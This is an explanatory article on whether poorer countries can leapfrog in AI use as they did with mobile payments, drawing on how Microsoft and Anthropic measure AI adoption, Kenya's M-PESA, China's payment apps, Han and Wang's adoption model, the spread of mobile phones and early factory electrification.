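# Can countries leapfrog in AI adoption the way they did with mobile payments?

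## What leapfrogging means and how AI use is counted

In development economics, leapfrogging means that a poorer country skips an older technology and goes straight to a newer one, or that it overtakes richer countries in using the newer one. The usual example is mobile money, which people hold and use through accounts on a mobile phone, without a bank. These services, especially Kenya's M-PESA, spread through parts of Africa where few people had bank cards. GZERO Media's *Will AI help or hurt Africa?* reported that by the autumn of 2024, delegates to United Nations and World Bank meetings were discussing whether artificial intelligence (AI) could bring a similar jump. Most of that debate concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request and is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

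In October 2025 Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, was asked whether developing countries could leapfrog into AI the way Africa had leapfrogged into mobile money. "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me," he answered, as Mohamed Shareef quotes him in GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*. *World Bank Chief 'Not Certain' Developing Nations Can Leapfrog With AI* (Harris, 2025) reported his doubt that same week. His reason was that "big AI" needs a great deal of computing power and electricity. According to *World Bank/IMF Annual Meetings* (Wasif, 2025), he told civil-society groups that most emerging markets have neither, and argued for "small AI", such as a farmer identifying a crop disease with a phone or a rural nurse diagnosing a rash with an app. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, was more hopeful. Reuters' *IMF chief urges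 developing nations to accelerate AI adoption* reports that she compared a leap with AI to these countries' earlier success with mobile payments, but said they would have to move fast and expand their electricity supply.

Ten months later Banga's institution, the World Bank, made the optimistic case at length in its *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The report says AI could bring medical, legal, educational and farming advice to billions of people who lack it, "doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century". The bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline" in the press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The release also warns that AI could widen the gaps between countries unless governments take deliberate action.

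Banga's doubt and the Bank's optimism conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different activities. A country needs vast amounts of computing power and electricity to build and run the largest AI models. To use one, a person in Lusaka needs a phone, a signal and a language that the model handles well, and the data centre can be in Virginia. The World Bank makes the same distinction when it separates adopting existing tools and adapting them to local needs from "advancing" the technology, which few poor countries can afford. Banga was still making the case for small AI in October 2026, when IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026) reported his praise for a project in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The success of mobile money lay in its wide use, so the fair comparison is with the use of AI.

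### Skipping and overtaking

Even when it refers only to use, "leapfrogging" has two meanings that people often confuse. It can mean skipping a stage of technology or overtaking the countries that went through it. Many countries skipped a stage by adopting mobile phones without ever giving most households a landline, yet they still trail rich countries in mobile phone use. The World Bank finds that phone ownership remains limited in low-income countries, and that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone.

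A country can also overtake a richer one without skipping a step. Microsoft's researchers estimated that about 40% of working-age people in Spain were using AI by mid-2025, compared with 26% in the much richer United States. Spain hadn't skipped a step, since nearly all its people were already online.

Mobile money was a leapfrog in both senses, which is why it is an attractive precedent. It is not obvious what stage a country would skip with AI. It might be the desktop computer. The World Bank's argument is closer to skipping the shortage of doctors, agronomists and teachers, which AI would ease before a country had trained enough of them. A country could do this and still have a far smaller share of its people using AI than the United States.

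### Speed, reach and depth

Economists call the spread of a technology through a population over time diffusion. One part of diffusion is the adoption lag, the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its arrival in a given country. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This comparison somewhat overstates how fast AI spread, because the older figures are for lower-income countries and the ChatGPT figure is for middle-income countries. Middle-income countries also hold roughly three-quarters of the world's population, so half of the traffic was less than a proportional share. And ChatGPT could reach them within six months only because they already had the internet.

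Once a technology has arrived, its reach is the share of people or firms that use it at all, and its depth is how much they use it and for what. The two can differ widely. One in five small firms that the World Bank surveyed across six developing economies uses AI chatbots, only modestly below the American share. But these firms use them mostly to look things up, write and translate, and few have changed how they operate.

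Depth of use matters more for AI than it did for mobile payments because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it affects the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Mobile money has a narrower purpose, and someone who can send and receive money by phone already has much of what it offers. The number of users therefore roughly measures the benefit of mobile money, but the benefit of AI can't be measured this way by counting people who have tried a chatbot.

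A complement is something a technology needs in order to be useful, such as electricity, internet access or skills. According to the World Bank, almost a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and over two-thirds lack reliable internet, so an AI tutor that needs both will be of limited use there. A legacy system is an older technology that already does part of the new one's job, as bank cards did for mobile payments. The argument for leapfrogging is that people without a legacy system have more reason to adopt the new technology. The same object can be a legacy system for one technology and a complement to another. A laptop already does part of a phone's job, for example, but it also gives people a way to use chatbots.

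### How Microsoft estimates AI User Share

Microsoft's AI User Share, the broadest comparison of countries, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains the method. The calculation starts with telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers and tablets send to Microsoft unless the owner refuses, and scales up from there to the whole population. An invented country with 50 million people of working age shows the steps.

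The first step in calculating AI User Share is to find the share of Microsoft's users who visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The calculation excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in the month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that this threshold covers all activity, not just time spent on AI. A single visit to a chatbot counts the same as daily use, so the measure shows how many people use AI, not how much they use it. Suppose this first step gives 30%.

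The researchers then adjust for users who refuse to share their data. Where fewer users than average agree, as in parts of Europe, they blend the country's figure with the world average. If the rate of agreement is half the average, the two figures get equal weight, so a country with a raw figure of 40% comes out at 30% when the world average is 20%. This makes estimates from sparse data more stable, but it also pulls unusual countries towards the world average. In the invented country, most people agree to share their data, so its figure of 30% doesn't change.

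The third step moves from Microsoft's users to the population. The researchers estimate the total number of computers and tablets by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market. In the invented country, ten million Windows devices and a market share of 80% make 12.5 million devices, or 0.25 for each person of working age. The researchers then rescale this ratio so that the least equipped country in the world scores 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1. If those two countries have 0.01 and 0.91 devices per person, the invented country scores 0.34. Multiplying this score by the 30% gives an estimate that about 10% of the working-age population uses AI on a computer. Microsoft's scale in effect credits the least equipped country with devices for a tenth of its working-age people, however few they really own.

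Phones come last. The researchers take the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country from StatCounter, a web-analytics firm, and assume that AI use divides in the same proportion. If *D* is the share who use AI on a computer and *r* is that ratio, the share who use it on a phone is *M* = *rD*, and

AI User Share = *D* + *M* − *DM*.

The final term subtracts people who use AI on both devices, assuming that use on one is independent of use on the other. The two probably go together, so the formula subtracts too few people and the result is slightly too high. For the invented country, with one and a half times as much mobile traffic as desktop traffic, the formula gives 24%, or 12 million users.

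With three times as much, it would end at 38%. The two results differ only in how much people browse on phones in general. So in countries where most people go online by phone, a large part of the estimate comes from an assumption about AI use on phones rather than from measurements of it. Where a country's ratio exceeds 1.8 times its regional average, the researchers use the regional average instead, which lowers the estimate in the places that rely most on phones.

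Microsoft's more recent description of the method, which Our World in Data quotes, adds internet access to the adjustments. In the original paper, Misra and colleagues account for internet access only at the end, when they divide AI User Share by the share of people online to get the rate of AI use among internet users.

### Where the estimate is weakest

Of the 147 economies in the original paper, 111 have their own estimates. The other 36, many of them in Africa, had too little data, so Microsoft gave each one the average for its region. Nigeria, Ghana and Benin are all listed at 8.71%, so these figures can't show whether Nigerians are adopting AI faster than their neighbours. The rates among people who are online are even less reliable. Burundi is assigned the East African average of 6.37%, and dividing that by the small share of Burundians who are online gives a rate of 55%, which is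 higher than Norway's but isn't based on an estimate of AI use in Burundi itself.

The researchers also warn that their data are thin for Russia, Iran and, in part, China. The gap in China matters most because the country is so large. Their list of tools includes DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen but not Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance.

A count of visits to named tools also misses AI inside other software. Someone who reads an AI-written answer above a page of search results, or asks an assistant a question within a messaging app, has used generative AI without opening any of the 19 tools. The count probably misses more use in the countries the leapfrogging argument is about, where people do most things inside a few phone apps.

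### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), published by the American company that makes the Claude chatbot, uses a sample of one million conversations with Claude to calculate each country's share of them. The Anthropic AI Usage Index is that share divided by the country's share of the working-age population. A value above 1 means that a country uses Claude more than expected for the size of its working-age population.

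The United States accounted for 21.6% of use and has an index of 3.62. Dividing its share of use by its index gives its share of the working-age population counted, about 6%. India accounted for 7.2% of use, the second-largest share, but its index is only 0.27 because it holds about 27% of that population. Per person of working age, Americans used Claude about thirteen times as much as Indians. Both population shares are larger than the countries' true shares of the world, which are nearer 4% and 19%, probably because the calculation leaves out countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, especially China. If so, an index of 1 is the average for the countries Anthropic serves, not for the world.

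The index counts conversations, not people, so it doesn't separate how many people use Claude from how much each person uses it. One programmer who talks to Claude all day counts as much as dozens of occasional users. The index is also relative, so if every country doubled its use, no country's index would change, and a country's index can fall while its use rises if use grows faster elsewhere. It covers only one company's product, the free and Pro versions of Claude, where more than a third of use is for computing tasks. The country figures exclude businesses that build Claude into their own software.

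These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Microsoft estimates that 41% of people in France use AI, compared with 26% in the United States, but Appel and colleagues put American use of Claude per person at nearly twice the French level. These estimates can both be correct, since a larger share of the French may use some AI tool while Americans use Claude more heavily.

Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, distort counts that locate people by internet address. A user in Moscow or Shanghai who reaches a blocked chatbot through a server in Singapore is counted in Singapore. The error is greatest for small countries that host many such servers, and it also lowers the counts for places where data are already scarcest.

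Both measures also leave out most of what Banga and the World Bank mean by small AI. Banga praised women farmers in Uttar Pradesh who diagnose crop diseases with basic mobile phones. In Ghana, the tutoring system Rori teaches mathematics by text message, and the World Bank credits it with nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 a student. Children's use of Rori isn't counted in Ghana's AI User Share, which is in any case the average for West Africa.

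## How mobile payments overtook cards in poorer countries

M-PESA, the Kenyan service that made mobile money famous, began as a tool for repaying small loans. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study prepared with Kenya's central bank, describes how the British phone company Vodafone tested it with local microlenders, using a grant from Britain's aid department. The pilots were hard to fit to the lenders' systems, so Vodafone and its Kenyan affiliate, Safaricom, dropped the loans and focused on helping people with city jobs send money to their families in the countryside, as many Kenyans already did.

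### M-PESA in Kenya

In 2006, the year before M-PESA launched, 19% of Kenyans had a bank account and the country had one cash machine for every 100,000 people. Nearly 30% had a mobile phone, and that share was growing much faster. People sent money home through bus companies, the post office or someone travelling that way. By late 2008, M-PESA had almost driven the bus companies and the post office out of the business. Most Kenyans had never used bank cards to send money, so the system M-PESA replaced for them was cash carried by bus.

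To send money, a customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper who already sells phone credit. The agent transfers the same value in electronic money from his own stock to the customer's account. The customer sends it to a relative's phone number through a SIM card menu, which works on the most basic handset, and the relative sells it to another agent for cash. Agents manage electronic money like any other stock (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023, *Mobile Money*). In Kenya, they have to buy about $1,000 of it before they start, and when they run out of electronic money or cash, they trade one for the other with Safaricom or a bank.

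Safaricom had 577 agents and 175,000 customers in June 2007, and 4,230 agents and four million customers fifteen months later. According to Han and Wang's *Technology Adoption and Leapfrogging* (2026), nearly 70% of Kenyan adults were using mobile payments within four years of the launch. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) reports that Kenya had 110,000 agents and only 2,700 cash machines by 2016. The agent network could grow faster than any bank could have built branches because it used existing shops.

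Kenya's central bank could have stopped M-PESA, but its lawyers concluded in January 2007 that the service was not banking, because customers kept control of their electronic money, nobody earned interest on it, and the cash behind it sat in a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom could not lend it out. In February the central bank sent Safaricom a letter of no objection, on condition that the company protect customers against fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for regulators and obey existing law. Kenya had no law on payment services run by companies other than banks, and a draft bill had still not entered Parliament by late 2008.

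Banks complained that Safaricom was doing the business of banks without the same regulatory burden, and in December 2008 Kenya's finance minister called for an audit. Suri and colleagues report that it found few problems. In 2010 the central bank let banks use shopkeepers as agents too. Ndung'u, a former governor of the central bank, credits this approach with much of what followed. The share of Kenyans with access to formal financial services rose from 26.7% in 2006 to over 75% in 2016.

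A friendly regulator and a network of shops did not guarantee success. Kenya's second phone company, Zain, launched a rival service called Sokotele in 2007, and it failed. A payment service becomes more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect, and Safaricom began with a large share of the country's phone customers. VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* reports that bringing in agents was not enough to raise households' use of mobile money in rural Uganda. Across Sub-Saharan Africa, the share of adults using a mobile money account rose from 12% in 2014 to 33% in 2021, which was fast but far short of what Kenya achieved in four years.

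### The effect on poverty

Much of M-PESA's standing in development policy rests on one estimate, that it lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's, out of extreme poverty. Suri and Jack surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and resurveyed them four times by 2014. They compared households that gained many agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with households in the same small administrative area that gained few. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because people who take up a new service early tend to differ in other ways.

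The gains were largest for households headed by women. Those that had gained six agents nearby consumed about 18.5% more per person in 2014 than those that had gained none, and were 9 percentage points less likely to live on less than $1.25 a day, in a sample where 43% were that poor. Suri and Jack reached the figure of 194,000 by applying the estimated effect to the average increase in agents and scaling the result up to the whole country. The same method gave an estimate of 185,000 women who had moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

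Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), reject these claims. They argue that the study lacks a control group and that agents set up where people are already better off, so prosperity brings agents rather than the reverse. Suri and Jack had partly anticipated the second objection. They found that, up to 2010, the spread of agents was not systematically related to households' earlier consumption or other characteristics, and they left out the later expansion because it probably did follow demand. Households with few new agents provide a rough comparison group, though nobody assigned agents at random.

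Bateman and colleagues also object that many tiny businesses fail, almost 46% of them within a year in one Kenyan survey, and that new traders take customers from old ones. This matters less than it seems to, because the 2014 survey recorded the consumption of households near agents whether or not they used M-PESA. It would therefore include failed traders and shopkeepers who had lost customers to new ones. It would miss only losses to people living further away, and missing those would exaggerate the benefit. Their point about debt is harder to answer. M-PESA made borrowing almost instant, and its partner lender M-Shwari had more than 15 million accounts. A household that spends borrowed money looks better off in a survey of consumption.

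Suri and Jack's results give further reason for caution. The average effect disappeared when they looked at growth in consumption since 2008 instead of its level in 2014, although households headed by women still gained. Over a third of the households outside Nairobi had dropped out of the survey by 2014, and the researchers had stopped surveying Nairobi. The 194,000 figure is best read as a rough extrapolation from a real but uneven effect.

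The evidence that mobile money helps people through bad times is firmer. According to J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion*, Kenyan households without mobile money cut their consumption by 7% when they lost income, while those with it did not cut theirs, because relatives could send help cheaply. *Mobile money, risk sharing and transaction costs* (2019) replicated the Kenyan result but did not find the larger benefit for rural people that its author expected. Batista and Vicente introduced mobile money in randomly chosen villages in Mozambique and found a similar effect (*Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, 2020).

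### Alipay and WeChat Pay in China

China's two big payment services grew out of other businesses. Alipay started in the early 2000s on Alibaba's shopping site, Taobao, where it held a buyer's money until the goods arrived. Tencent added WeChat Pay to its messaging app in 2013, and the service won many of its early users the following Chinese New Year, when people sent each other the customary gifts of cash through the app. In shops, both services relied on printed QR codes that customers scanned with their phones, so a noodle stall could take electronic payments without a card terminal. By 2017, people in China were making 276.8 billion mobile payments a year, or about 200 per person.

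Han and Wang cite research showing that China's technology firms promoted mobile payments to sell loans, using what they learned about each customer from the payments. Alibaba and Tencent could therefore afford to charge little for payments and earn their money elsewhere.

In China, unlike Kenya, most adults already had bank accounts and usually topped up their phone wallets from them. China skipped less than Kenya did because banks remained part of the system, and phones mainly replaced cash and card terminals in shops.

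### Cards and mobile payments in 94 countries

Kenya and China are the usual examples, but are they typical? Han, of Peking University, and Wang, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, compiled figures for 94 countries that produced 91.4% of the world's output in 2017. They distinguish card-substituting payments, such as M-PESA, which bypass banks and cards, from card-complementing payments, such as Apple Pay, which put an existing card or bank account on a phone. Low- and middle-income countries mostly use the first kind, while most rich countries use the second. The figures for card-substituting payments come from the World Bank's survey of adults, and those for card-complementing payments come from eMarketer, a market research firm.

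Debit cards are much more common in richer countries. Each doubling of GDP per person is associated with an increase of about 13 percentage points in the share of adults who have one, and income accounts for 81% of the variation between countries. The same calculation shows no relationship between income and mobile payments.

Han and Wang find a pattern only after they set aside the 35 countries where fewer than 10% of adults used mobile payments and sort the other 59 by income. Use rises with income among countries below $2,500 a head, falls between $2,500 and $25,000, and rises again above $25,000. A doubling of income is associated with about 8 percentage points more users in the poorest group and 7 points fewer in the middle one. (The paper's figures of 11.3% and 10.7% are for a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income, which a doubling raises by only 0.69.) The slope among rich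 countries is about a quarter as steep as among the poorest, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no relationship.

Even with the countries sorted this way, income accounts for only about 7% of the variation in mobile payment use. Han and Wang say that circumstances specific to each country may have played a large part.

Han and Wang also leave out more than a third of the countries, which is a big step. Their reason is that a payment method can fail to spread because shops and customers are each waiting for the other to adopt it, and the pattern still holds if they lower the cut-off to 5%. But the pattern then covers only countries where mobile payments had caught on, and doesn't show how likely they were to catch on in the first place. A poor country without cards could also end up among the 35 left out.

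Mobile payments overtook cards but not cash. *Is Africa leapfrogging credit and debit cards?* (African Business, 2026) reports that mobile money handled 38 billion of Africa's 41 billion instant payments in 2023, but cash still accounts for between 70% and 90% of all transactions on the continent.

### Why a card holder has less reason to switch

Han and Wang explain the rise, fall and rise with a model in which cash, cards and mobile payments arrive in turn. Everyone can use cash, but it is costly to handle and keep safe. Each later method has a fixed cost to start using it, which includes money, equipment and learning, but then takes a smaller share of what a person spends. Han and Wang leave the phone itself out of the fixed cost of mobile payments, on the grounds that most people already had one.

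The running costs of cash and debit cards come from a European Central Bank study. Han and Wang estimated the other figures by choosing values that made the model fit the adoption data.

| Method | Running cost per $100 spent | Fixed cost of starting |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2.30 (τh) | none |
| Card | $1.40 (τd) | $589.83 (kd) |
| Mobile payment without a card | $1.395 (τm) | $175.76 (km) |
| Mobile add-on for a card holder | $1.395 (τm) | $78.17 (kam) |

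Take a woman who pays in cash and is deciding whether to get a card this year or next. Getting it now saves her τh − τd on every dollar she spends in the meantime. Waiting lets her put off the fixed cost for a year, which is worth (1 − β)kd to her, where β is the value today of a dollar next year. After that her position is the same either way. If she spends her whole income *I*, she should get the card now when

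(τh − τd) × *I* ≥ (1 − β)kd, or *I* ≥ (1 − β)kd / (τh − τd).

Han and Wang set the discount factor in their model at 0.95, so putting off a payment of $589.83 is worth about $29.49. A card saves 0.9 cents on the dollar, so it saves that much at a yearly income of about $3,277 ($29.49 / 0.009). People use cash until their income passes that level, then get a card.

By the same reasoning, someone without a card takes up mobile payments once their income reaches (1 − β)km / (τh − τm). Mobile payments cost much less to adopt than cards and save users slightly more, so this threshold is only $971. For the same two reasons, nobody in the model who lacks a card will get one once mobile payments exist.

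Someone who already has a card compares paying by phone with paying by card, not with paying in cash. Adding mobile payments to her card costs the least of the three options to start using, but it saves her only half a cent on every $100 she spends. It is therefore worth having only if her income is above (1 − β)kam / (τd − τm), which is $78,170. For each dollar spent, a cash user gains 181 times as much from mobile payments as a card holder does.

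### From individual choices to countries

A country's adoption rate depends on how many of its people are above each threshold. Han and Wang assume that incomes follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of people earning more than *X* is e^(−*X*/λ) when the mean income is λ. With both kinds of mobile payment on offer, the share of people using one in the year they arrive is

e^(−971/λ) − e^(−3,342/λ) + e^(−78,170/λ).

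This is everyone who earns enough to prefer the phone to cash, minus those who already hold cards, plus the card holders rich enough to want the add-on. The card threshold is $3,342 here instead of $3,277 because card holders made their choice a year earlier and incomes have since grown by 2%.

In a country with a mean income of $1,918, about 60.3% of people earn more than $971, enough to prefer paying by phone to paying in cash. But 17.5% already have cards, and practically nobody earns $78,170, the income at which card holders adopt mobile payments too. That leaves 43% using mobile payments, the peak among poorer countries. In a country with a mean income of $30,318, nearly 97% earn enough to prefer a phone to cash, but 90% already have cards, and few of them earn enough to add mobile payments.

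For their main estimates, Han and Wang assume each country has only one kind of mobile payment, whichever more people would use. Adoption is then 8% at $30,318 and recovers to 27% at $60,000. The table also includes the results with both kinds available.

| Mean income | Card holders before mobile payments arrive | Mobile users, one kind on offer | Mobile users, both kinds on offer | Mobile users, both kinds on offer and running cost cut to 1.3% |
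|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,918 | 18% | 43% | 43% | 59% |
| $30,318 | 90% | 8% | 15% | 95% |
| $60,000 | 95% | 27% | 31% | 98% |

So a country can have more than five times the mobile payment use of one that is sixteen times as rich. The model also fits the United States well. At the American mean income of $53,356, it predicts that 23% of people use the add-on, close to the actual 24.6% in Han and Wang's data for 2017.

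### When the overtaking disappears

The last column of the table shows what happens when the running cost of mobile payments falls from 1.395% to 1.3% of spending and nothing else changes. A cash user's threshold falls only slightly, from $971 to $879. But a card holder now saves ten cents on every $100 instead of half a cent, so her threshold drops from $78,170 to about $3,900. Most people in rich countries earn more than that, so they switch almost at once. Adoption reaches 59% at $1,918 and 95% at $30,318, so the richer country is ahead again.

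The lack of cards was therefore only part of the explanation. Poorer countries could overtake richer ones because paying by phone was much better than paying with cash but only very slightly better than paying by card. If phones had been clearly better than cards, Americans would have switched too, and their higher incomes would have kept them ahead. This matters for AI because it may be much more than a slight improvement for people who already have computers and search engines.

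For payments like M-PESA, Han and Wang state that overtaking requires km / (τd − τm) to be greater than (1 + *g*)kd / (τh − τd), where *g* is income growth. The income at which card holders switch must be higher than the income at which they got their cards, or they would all switch immediately. For the add-on, kam replaces km. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. At a running cost of 1.3%, the add-on still meets it, with a threshold of about $3,900 against $3,342, but overtaking no longer occurs.

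Rising incomes would also put rich countries back in front, but far more slowly. Han and Wang calculate that with growth of 2% a year, it would take around 160 years before mobile payment use rose steadily with income across all countries. They note that births and deaths, which the model ignores, would speed this up.

This explanation depends on a gap of 0.005 percentage points between the running costs of phones and cards, which nobody measured directly. Han and Wang inferred it from the shape of the adoption curve, mainly from the incomes at which use peaks and bottoms out. The standard error on mobile's running cost is 0.143 points, almost thirty times the gap, and 1.3% is well within one standard error of the estimate. The model shows that a tiny advantage over cards would produce the pattern in the data, but we need other evidence to tell whether the advantage really was that small.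 Han and Wang cite some from a 2019 survey by the Pew Charitable Trusts, in which Americans regarded their existing ways of paying as good enough, convenient and well protected.

### What the model does not explain

The model underpredicts mobile payment use in Kenya and China. More than 60% of adults in each country used mobile payments in 2017, but the model's peak for poorer countries is 43%. At a mean income of $9,000, close to China's at the time, it predicts only about 21%. Han and Wang acknowledge that the model alone cannot explain why both countries are so far ahead of the United States. They point to the Kenyan practice of sending money from town to village and to the Chinese firms' interest in selling loans.

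The model can be made to fit Kenya by assuming that M-PESA was unusually cheap to join. Han and Wang suggest a fixed cost of $51, which raises predicted use at an income of $1,918 from 43% to about 69%. Nearby agents and accounts that take minutes to open could well have made joining that cheap. If so, the agents, the regulator and Safaricom's existing customers explain much of Kenya's lead, and the absence of cards explains only why that lead was possible.

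The fixed costs are uncertain in other countries too. Han and Wang estimated them from surveys of individuals in 26 low-income countries and found a median of $639 for cards and $445 for mobile money. Cards still cost more to start using, as the argument requires, but $445 is two and a half times the $175.76 used in the main model. Using $445 in the formula instead would reduce predicted adoption at $1,918 from 43% to about 10%.

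A larger omission is the network effect. In the basic model, each person decides whether to join regardless of how many others have. In reality, shops and customers each have little reason to adopt a payment method until the other group does. Han and Wang think such coordination failures may explain why some countries use mobile payments far less than others with similar incomes. They suggest that agreed standards or rewards for early users might encourage both groups to adopt.

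An extended version of the model includes shops, but its explanation for overtaking stays the same. Shops usually charge the same price however a customer pays, so customers ignore the savings to the shop and too few switch to mobile payments. In this version, a subsidy covering half the fixed cost of mobile payments comes close to the best outcome for society. Poorer countries gain most from it because their people are moving from cash.

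In the model, a country that is slow to adopt mobile payments also does not necessarily have a worse payment system. Paying by card costs an American $1.40 of every $100, and paying by phone costs a Kenyan $1.395. Paying in cash costs a Kenyan $2.30, and many more people still use cash in Kenya than in the United States. Counting all future savings, Han and Wang value the arrival of mobile payments at about $125 a person in a country with a mean income of $2,100 and $51 in the United States. In the poorest countries, where the mean income is around $300, it is worth only $14 a person because most people still use cash.

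In Han and Wang's main estimates, rich countries keep the more efficient payment systems even after other countries overtake them in mobile payment use, partly because costs are assumed to be the same everywhere. When Han and Wang lower the fixed cost of mobile payments to $51 in all developing countries, the efficiency gap narrows but generally remains. Most developing countries catch up with the rich countries or pass them only when the cost falls to about $5.

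## Why mobile phones skipped a stage and electricity did not

Han and Wang could leave the phone out of the cost of mobile payments because people already had phones from an earlier leapfrog. Africa had about 8.2 million landlines in 1998 and added only 2.4 million over the next ten years, according to Aker and Mbiti's *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (2010). Mobile subscriptions rose from 16 million in 2000 to 376 million in 2008. By then Sub-Saharan Africa had ten mobile phones for every landline, but barely a quarter of its people had electricity.

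Although landlines and electricity both reach a house by wire, poor countries had a good substitute for the telephone wire long before they had one for the power line.

### How mobile networks replaced landlines

A landline company has to run wires along the roads, into each community and then to every house. Where houses are far apart, the last stretch may cost more than the customer would ever spend on calls. A mobile base station serves everyone within five to ten kilometres, and adding another customer in that area costs the company almost nothing. Even at five kilometres, a station covers about 79 square kilometres, or nearly 4,000 people in a district with 50 people per square kilometre.

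The landlines that existed were hard to get and unreliable. Kenyan firms waited 100 days on average for one, and most paid a bribe to get it. The average bribe was $117, when the country's annual output per person was $780. Firms with a line lost service for 36 days a year. By 2003, between 83% and 93% of the firms in surveys of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had mobile phones. The American card holders in Han and Wang's model had little reason to switch because their cards worked well, but East African firms had a legacy system bad enough to give them a reason.

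For most people, though, a mobile phone replaced a journey. A trader in Niger who wanted to know the price of grain at a market 65 kilometres away had to spend two to four hours travelling there and back. Aker and Mbiti estimate that phoning instead halved the cost of finding out. A call to another network cost 38 cents a minute, about 40% of a household's daily income, but could still be cheaper than the trip.

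Prepaid credit made phones usable for people without a bank account or a regular wage. Mohammed Ibrahim, founder of the African phone company Celtel, said mobile phones could not have worked in Africa without prepaid credit "because it's a cash society". Phone companies sold credit in small amounts through the shops where people already bought soap and staple foods. In Kenya, shops like these later became M-PESA agents.

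Competition made mobile calls cheaper. In 1997 more than three-quarters of the countries in Sub-Saharan Africa had no mobile network, and the rest had monopolies. By 2009 every country had a network, and about half had fully opened their markets to competition. The GSMA, the phone companies' trade association, found that call prices fell by at least 31% after partial liberalisation and by up to 90% after full liberalisation. Before Central African markets opened, a call from Kinshasa to Brazzaville, three kilometres away, went through London or New York. Ethiopia kept its monopoly, and only 2% of its people had a subscription, compared with 98% in Botswana. Botswana is also far richer, so competition can't explain the whole difference.

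Handsets became cheaper but were still a significant expense. The cheapest phone in Kenya cost half the average monthly income, and the cheapest in Niger cost as much as five days' millet for a family of five. People coped by sharing phones. In 2009, 47% of Kenyans owned a phone, but 80% could use one. Subscription figures are a poor count of users because they miss people who borrow a phone and count people with several SIM cards more than once.

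Even mobile companies underestimated demand. In 1999, Safaricom forecast that Kenya would have three million mobile subscribers by 2020. By 2009, Safaricom alone had more than 14 million.

Mobile networks let these countries skip the wire to each house, but they still needed most other infrastructure. Most towers ran on diesel generators because the electricity supply was unreliable, and one Nigerian company had to install its own power at 3,600 towers. Towers also need links to each other and to the rest of the world, by radio, fibre-optic cable or undersea cable. Research cited by Aker and Mbiti found that companies were less likely to build on high or steep ground or far from main roads and cities.

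Skipping a technology can also leave a country without the infrastructure a later one needs. Early broadband ran over telephone lines, so a country with few landlines could offer it to few people. When Aker and Mbiti wrote, only about 4% of Africans had internet access, and 98% of Kenya's internet subscribers used the mobile network.

### Why factories gained so little from early electric motors

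Electricity arrived in American factories in 1883, but most of the gains came in the 1920s. The delay came from how factories distributed power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system, in which one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

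The first large electric motors replaced the steam engine but nothing else in the factory. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Factories then began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Finally, under unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

Unit drive changed the building as well as the power supply. Without overhead shafts, a factory could have a single storey and lighter walls, and its owner could arrange machines in the order they were used. Materials moved through the factory faster, and one department could shut for changes without stopping the others.

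The economic historian Paul David drew on this history in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* to try to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) restates his argument. Factories built for steam still worked, and it did not pay to tear them down just to use electricity properly. Owners added motors to the old buildings and put up new ones only when they needed them. Regional utilities also did not supply cheap power until after about 1914.

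In 1919 electric motors supplied just over half of the power that drove machinery in American factories, but the output that manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital had grown by only 0.2% a year over the previous decade. In the 1920s it grew by 5.3% a year, while the share of electric power rose to nearly 80%. Devine's figures show that output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years.

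Electricity doesn't explain all of the growth in productivity. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before. Employers became choosier about hiring and kept workers longer. David and Wright think that these changes and the new factories reinforced each other. Britain's factories were about as electrified as America's by the end of the 1930s, but the same measure of productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937.

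Japan is a partial exception, because some of its small workshops did leapfrog with electricity. By 1930 Japanese factories had switched to electric power more completely than American ones, using only borrowed technology. Many small workshops had never mechanised because a steam engine was too expensive for the amount of work they did. Small electric motors were affordable, so weavers went straight from hand looms to electric power looms. Small match factories bought German machines and ran them with small motors, which helped them survive against two much larger companies.

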